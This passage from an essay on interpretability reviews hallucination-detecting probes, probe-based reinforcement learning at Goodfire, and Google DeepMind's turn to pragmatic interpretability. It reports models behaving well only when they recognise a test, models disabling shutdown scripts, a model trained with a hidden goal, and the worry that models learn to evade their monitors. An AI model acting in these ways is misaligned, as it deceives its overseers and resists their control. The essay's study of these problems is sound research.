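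Accuracy rose least for Qwen 2.5 7B, the least accurate of the five models. Without a probe, it answered 79.4% of the questions and got 5.5% of those right. With the probe, it answered 11.2% and got 11.3% of those right. The probe can withhold wrong answers but can't correct them, and almost nine in ten of the remaining answers were still wrong.

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production use. They point to the loss of about half the correct answers, and to the roughly 30% of false details in long text that even the best probes miss at a 10% false positive rate. They also list errors that the method does not target, including false relationships between real people or things, faulty reasoning, and statements that contradict a document the user has supplied. The MATH results suggest that the probes detect some reasoning errors anyway, but the researchers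 don't know how far this extends.

### Later work on similar detectors

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* also covers token-by-token detection of false entities. It reports that neural-network probes detect hallucinations better than linear probes, which it describes as capturing only shallow patterns. This is consistent with the advantage of LoRA probes in the original experiments. The weighted sum of activations that a linear probe computes is useful, but it leaves some of the available information unused.

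*OpenHalDet* (2026), a broader benchmark, reports less encouraging results for reading hidden states in general. It covers eight kinds of task, including question answering, summarising, mathematics and code. On Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state detector called ICR Probe had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.74. On six of the eight tasks, it did worse than the average of four methods that use only the model's text, for example by checking whether several answers agree. These scores show that access to a model's activations does not guarantee a better detector. They do not contradict the results of Obeso and colleagues, who tested a different detector.

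### Using probes to train a model

Prasad and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, went further and used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds each factual detail, and a second judges whether it is hallucinated. Both are nonlinear and use attention to combine information from many tokens. When the second probe flags a detail, the system prompts Gemma to keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes then grade the correction or retraction, and their scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

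The probes were more precise than in the original experiments. Untrained Gemma wrote 17.5 false details per answer, and the probes caught about 11 of them, with only 1.2 false alarms. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, however. Prasad and colleagues had about three times as many labelled answers and did not count details as false merely because Gemini could not confirm them. Also, when the probes flagged a detail that Gemini had not labelled false, Gemini searched again, and the flag counted as correct if the new search found an error.

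The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. To get it, the researchers had the trained model generate 32 possible responses to each alarm, and used the probes to help choose one. The reduction has several parts, which the researchers' averages over three training runs make clear:

| Setting | False details per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma, left to write alone | 15.8 |
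| Trained Gemma, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after credit for successful corrections and retractions | 7.4 |

Training accounts for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from Gemma making fewer mistakes after corrections are inserted into its answer. The last 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves, minus the harm done by false alarms. Retractions were more common than successful corrections, so many of the "removed" hallucinations are still in the text, followed by a statement that the model isn't sure.

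Much of the benefit does not require the training. Untrained Gemma, given the same alarms and with its own corrections inserted, hallucinated about 31% less. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using probes as monitors than as rewards, although the training clearly added something. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on labelled corrections and retractions, which reduced hallucinations by 39% in a single run.

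Training also made Gemma more likely to drop or change true details that the probes had flagged by mistake. It kept between 29% and 44% of these details before training and almost none afterwards. This happened because the reward scheme gave points for good corrections and retractions but none for keeping a claim. The damage was limited because there was only about one false alarm per answer, but a less precise detector would cause more.

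In about 3% of answers, an inserted correction derailed the text. One answer about Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States began with a successful correction. The model later wrote that it did not know of any such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search judged all these outcomes and had also labelled the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels are therefore consistent by construction. If Gemini regularly misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the mistake, the reward can pass it on to Gemma, and the final evaluation will count it as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but their account of these checks gives no error rate. The 58% would be more convincing if a different model or human judges reproduced it.

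The experiment does give better evidence for using probes instead of simply asking the model. The researchers had untrained Gemma write 256 possible responses to each hallucination, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings out of ten. Choosing with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. The blog version, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons why a model might fail to use what its activations contain. The model may not treat the task as strictly factual, since people also ask models to write fiction. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write it.

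Prasad and colleagues also checked whether Gemma had learned to evade the probes, the usual worry when a model is trained against its own monitor. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not earn a higher reward by changing its activations without changing its text. The probes caught 62% of false details before training and 61% after it. The researchers warn that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

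## What part did the hallucination probes play in the change of approach?

The hallucination probes came too late to have caused the decision on sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's team announced in March 2025. Obeso and colleagues labelled their training data with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May, and published their paper in August. They may have tried earlier versions of the probes by March, but the results in the paper did not yet exist.

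The paper was also not the DeepMind team's work. Obeso did the project through MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety, and the paper lists MATS and ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, as its affiliations. But Nanda was the main supervisor and directed some grant money to the project, so he probably knew how well the probes worked before most people did.

In the 80,000 Hours interview in July, Nanda gave two reasons for his enthusiasm about probes. One was his team's experiment on harmful requests. The other was work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic, which showed that probes on the most capable models could detect people seeking help with bioweapons or cybercrime. He did not mention hallucinations, although the interview would have been a natural place to do so if early results from the hallucination probes had changed his mind.

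He had also worked out much of the new approach by then. He advised researchers to try the simplest method first, drop any complexity that doesn't improve the result, judge their work by measurable tasks, and distrust their own findings. He described his change of view as a move from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". The unpublished probe results may have encouraged him, but he had enough other reasons to change his view.

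### The pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the change in full on 1 December 2025. The team's main goal was no longer ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to explain nearly all of a network's internal computation. The team now wanted to work on problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

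The researchers start from a long-term goal, which they call a North Star. They usually can't test it directly because it concerns future models, so they pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

By this standard, much of their work in 2024 had a poor target. They had spent months reducing the error in SAEs' reconstructions of activations without knowing how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let them do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

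The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, steering it or training a probe, and trying something more complex only when these fail. In the team's view, researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

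The team's leading example has nothing to do with hallucinations. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user, and took the difference:

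v = h(test) − h(real)

They then subtracted v from the activations while the model ran. This technique is called steering, and v is a steering vector. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

SAEs did no better than this vector, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with a concept as abstract as being tested. One difficulty with steering is that v might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the 8% rather than revealed it. The team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers have to check for it.

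### How the December posts use the paper

The main post never mentions the hallucination probes. They appear once in its companion, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, where Google DeepMind lists promising research areas. In a passage on monitoring, the team writes that Obeso and colleagues showed that "dedicated dataset construction yields state-of-the-art hallucination probes".

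The point about datasets is well supported, since probes trained only on the cheaper short answers did clearly worse on long ones. The "state-of-the-art" claim is harder to judge, because Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with uncertainty scores and with asking the model, but not with other researchers' hallucination probes.

This emphasis on data fits the team's view of SAEs in the main post that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset of it. The hallucination probes would have been a good example of this, but the team used others.

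Probes are appealing largely because they need little compute. The companion post proposes them as the first layer of a monitoring system, in which a probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower monitor that needs more compute. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of running the second monitor on only the most suspicious 1% of cases, which cuts its compute use about a hundredfold.

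The hallucination probes would save much less than that. In the earlier example, where 100 of every 1,000 details were invented, the detector flagged 160 details. Sending only those to a fact-checker would cut the cost about sixfold, if every detail costs the same to check, but three in ten errors would never reach the fact-checker.

It is also debatable whether detecting hallucinations is a proxy task at all. The team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, where the goal is to solve a present-day problem rather than use it to measure progress towards something else. Obeso and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who rely on models for medical or legal advice, which puts their paper closer to applied work. In the companion post, the team also welcomes applied work because it provides feedback.

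### The missing comparison

Unlike the steering example, the hallucination paper doesn't compare a simple method with SAEs, so it shows that probes can work well on a hard task but not that an SAE would have done worse.

Leaving SAEs out is consistent with method minimalism, since the simple method worked and the researchers didn't need a complex one. But because the paper left SAEs out, it isn't further evidence against them.

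Obeso and colleagues knew of a study that included SAEs, because they took their rule for selecting trivia questions from it. In that study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI tested several kinds of probe on a version of GPT-4o. One task was to tell right from wrong answers to SimpleQA questions, and Obeso and colleagues later used SimpleQA to test withholding answers. The other tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence and judging whether film reviews were positive.

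Their SAE had about half a million latents. They selected latents for each task as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but found that keeping the top 1,000 generally worked well. In the max-pooled version, the probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text.

Tillman and Mossing concluded that SAE probes outperform probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at the time of use. When more is available, they recommend "prompted probing", which means adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probing the activations that follow. Simply asking the model was a reasonable alternative, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

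This conclusion goes against the DeepMind team's experience, but it doesn't show how well an SAE would detect invented details in long answers, because SimpleQA answers are short and each gets a single score. Some of the SAE probes' advantage may also come from combining information across the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that a similar advantage shrank when ordinary probes could do this too.

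A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run an SAE on each token's activation, train a probe on the SAE's latents with the same labels and loss, and score it on the same long answers. The labelled data are public. The result is hard to predict, because Goodfire's classifiers for personal data also worked token by token, and the SAE version generalized better to real traffic.

### Discovering concepts and detecting them

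Three of the people behind the hallucination probes had already used SAEs to study hallucinations. Javier Ferrando, Obeso, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda presented that work, *Do I Know This Entity?*, at a conference in April 2025. According to the DeepMind team, Obeso and Ferrando were exploring hallucinations with SAEs when they found latents that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. Other latents seemed to be active only when it didn't.

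A latent can be active alongside a behaviour without affecting it, so the researchers tested for cause by steering. Pushing the model's activations along one of these directions made it invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, and steering the other way made it answer "I don't know" to simple questions.

The team admits that many methods can find a vector that disrupts a model's refusals. It considers this one more interesting because it found the latents by looking for signs of recognition, without reference to refusal, and these turned out to affect whether the model answered.

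A model can recognise a subject and still get a detail wrong. Llama presumably recognised Riley v. California, for example, but made up the victim's name. A detector built only on recognition latents would probably miss errors like this. Obeso and colleagues cite the earlier project as related work but don't test its latents as a detector.

The DeepMind team says the project was valuable mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration, and less for what it revealed about hallucinations. The team now gives SAEs that role. In his talk, Nanda said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but that they perform worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers know which concept they want to detect or manipulate.

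Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that it reconciles the conflicting results on SAEs, because the failures mostly involve acting on known concepts, while the successes involve discovering unknown ones. They suggest using SAEs in AI auditing and in the social and health sciences.

Nanda's favourite example of discovery is an experiment led by Sam Marks at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. The DeepMind team cautions that the contestants' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task amounted to a sophisticated search for them. A model with a real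 hidden goal might not have such documents in its training data.

The division between discovery and detection is a useful guide, but it has exceptions. SAE probes did well in tests by Goodfire and by Tillman and Mossing, even though the targets, personal data and wrong answers to trivia questions, were already known. The DeepMind team mentions Goodfire's result in a footnote as an "interesting counterpoint". SAEs and probes can also help each other, as when the team's SAE revealed the question marks that would have misled its probes for harmful intent.

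### Why deception is harder to label

A web search can show whether Llama gave the right date for a shooting, but not whether a model is lying, because lying also depends on what the model believes. The hallucination probes were made by using labels that are expensive to produce to train a detector that takes little compute to run. The difficulty of labelling lies limits how far this method will extend to the dangers that most concern Nanda's team.

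Nanda raised the problem in the July interview, using a hypothetical dataset of supposed deception in which 30% of the examples actually showed a model being honest but confidently wrong. A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect false statements in general. It could then score well on test data with the same labelling errors and still miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

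An investigation by the DeepMind team shows how easily such a label can be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Someone building a dataset of scheming models might well have included these cases as examples of scheming.

The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model, since it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade Research, whose demonstration had prompted the investigation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

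Researchers can get reliable labels by training a model to have a particular bad property, as Marks's team did with the hidden goal. They call such a model a model organism. They know what they trained into it, but it may represent deception differently from a model whose deception arose by itself. Nanda told 80,000 Hours he would not be surprised if ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also represented deception differently. A probe that works on one kind of model may therefore fail on another.

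The companion post calls one existing deception probe "a nice proof of concept", but warns of "significant conceptual issues with naive approaches". The main post gives an example of a bad proxy, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these thoughts but fail on a model with a real strategy. The team thinks it would be reasonable to delay lie detection research until better natural examples exist.

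The recipe is easier to apply to misuse. A person can read a request for help with a cyberattack and label it without knowing what the model believes. Attackers can change their wording to avoid detection, but researchers can collect and label the new attempts.

### The case for basic science

The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that it could steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this argument in the comments on the main post. He thinks that major breakthroughs tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them, and that a rule requiring work to prove useful within ten years would have made things worse.

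The team concedes that this "might be true" and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It wants some of the field to continue this work, but expects researchers to do too much of it because many find it the most appealing. It therefore thinks the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards pragmatism. It also thinks that identifying a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

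Rohin Shah, who the team says influenced its thinking, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo answered that he does not think deep understanding is the only way to avoid disaster. He worries that engineering fixes depend on luck and can do harm, but he considers mechanistic interpretability one of the few areas of AI safety that are robustly good.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, wrote a longer reply, *In Defense of Curiosity*, and another, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared on 5 December.

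Nanda had set out some of the arguments for ambitious research himself in July. Its supporters think that researchers may come to understand enough of a model that the rest doesn't matter. They also point out that ambitious research produced SAEs, which even Nanda finds useful, and that a method can lose to simple ones today and overtake them in a few years. Nanda called the argument about SAEs fairly reasonable. He was less persuaded by the argument about later success, because a method that will be valuable in two years should usually be useful for something now, and because a promise of later success is hard to disprove.

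The DeepMind team's own examples give Ngo some support. Lindsey's team began steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 after wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Obeso and Ferrando found the recognition latents while exploring. Both groups confirmed their discovery with a measurable test, as the DeepMind team recommends, but the test did not lead them to it.

Another project that Lindsey supervised fits the two-week limit less well. Its researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They arrived at a practical test only after that, when they checked whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task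 from the start. But it argues that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find, and that most researchers have neither advantage.
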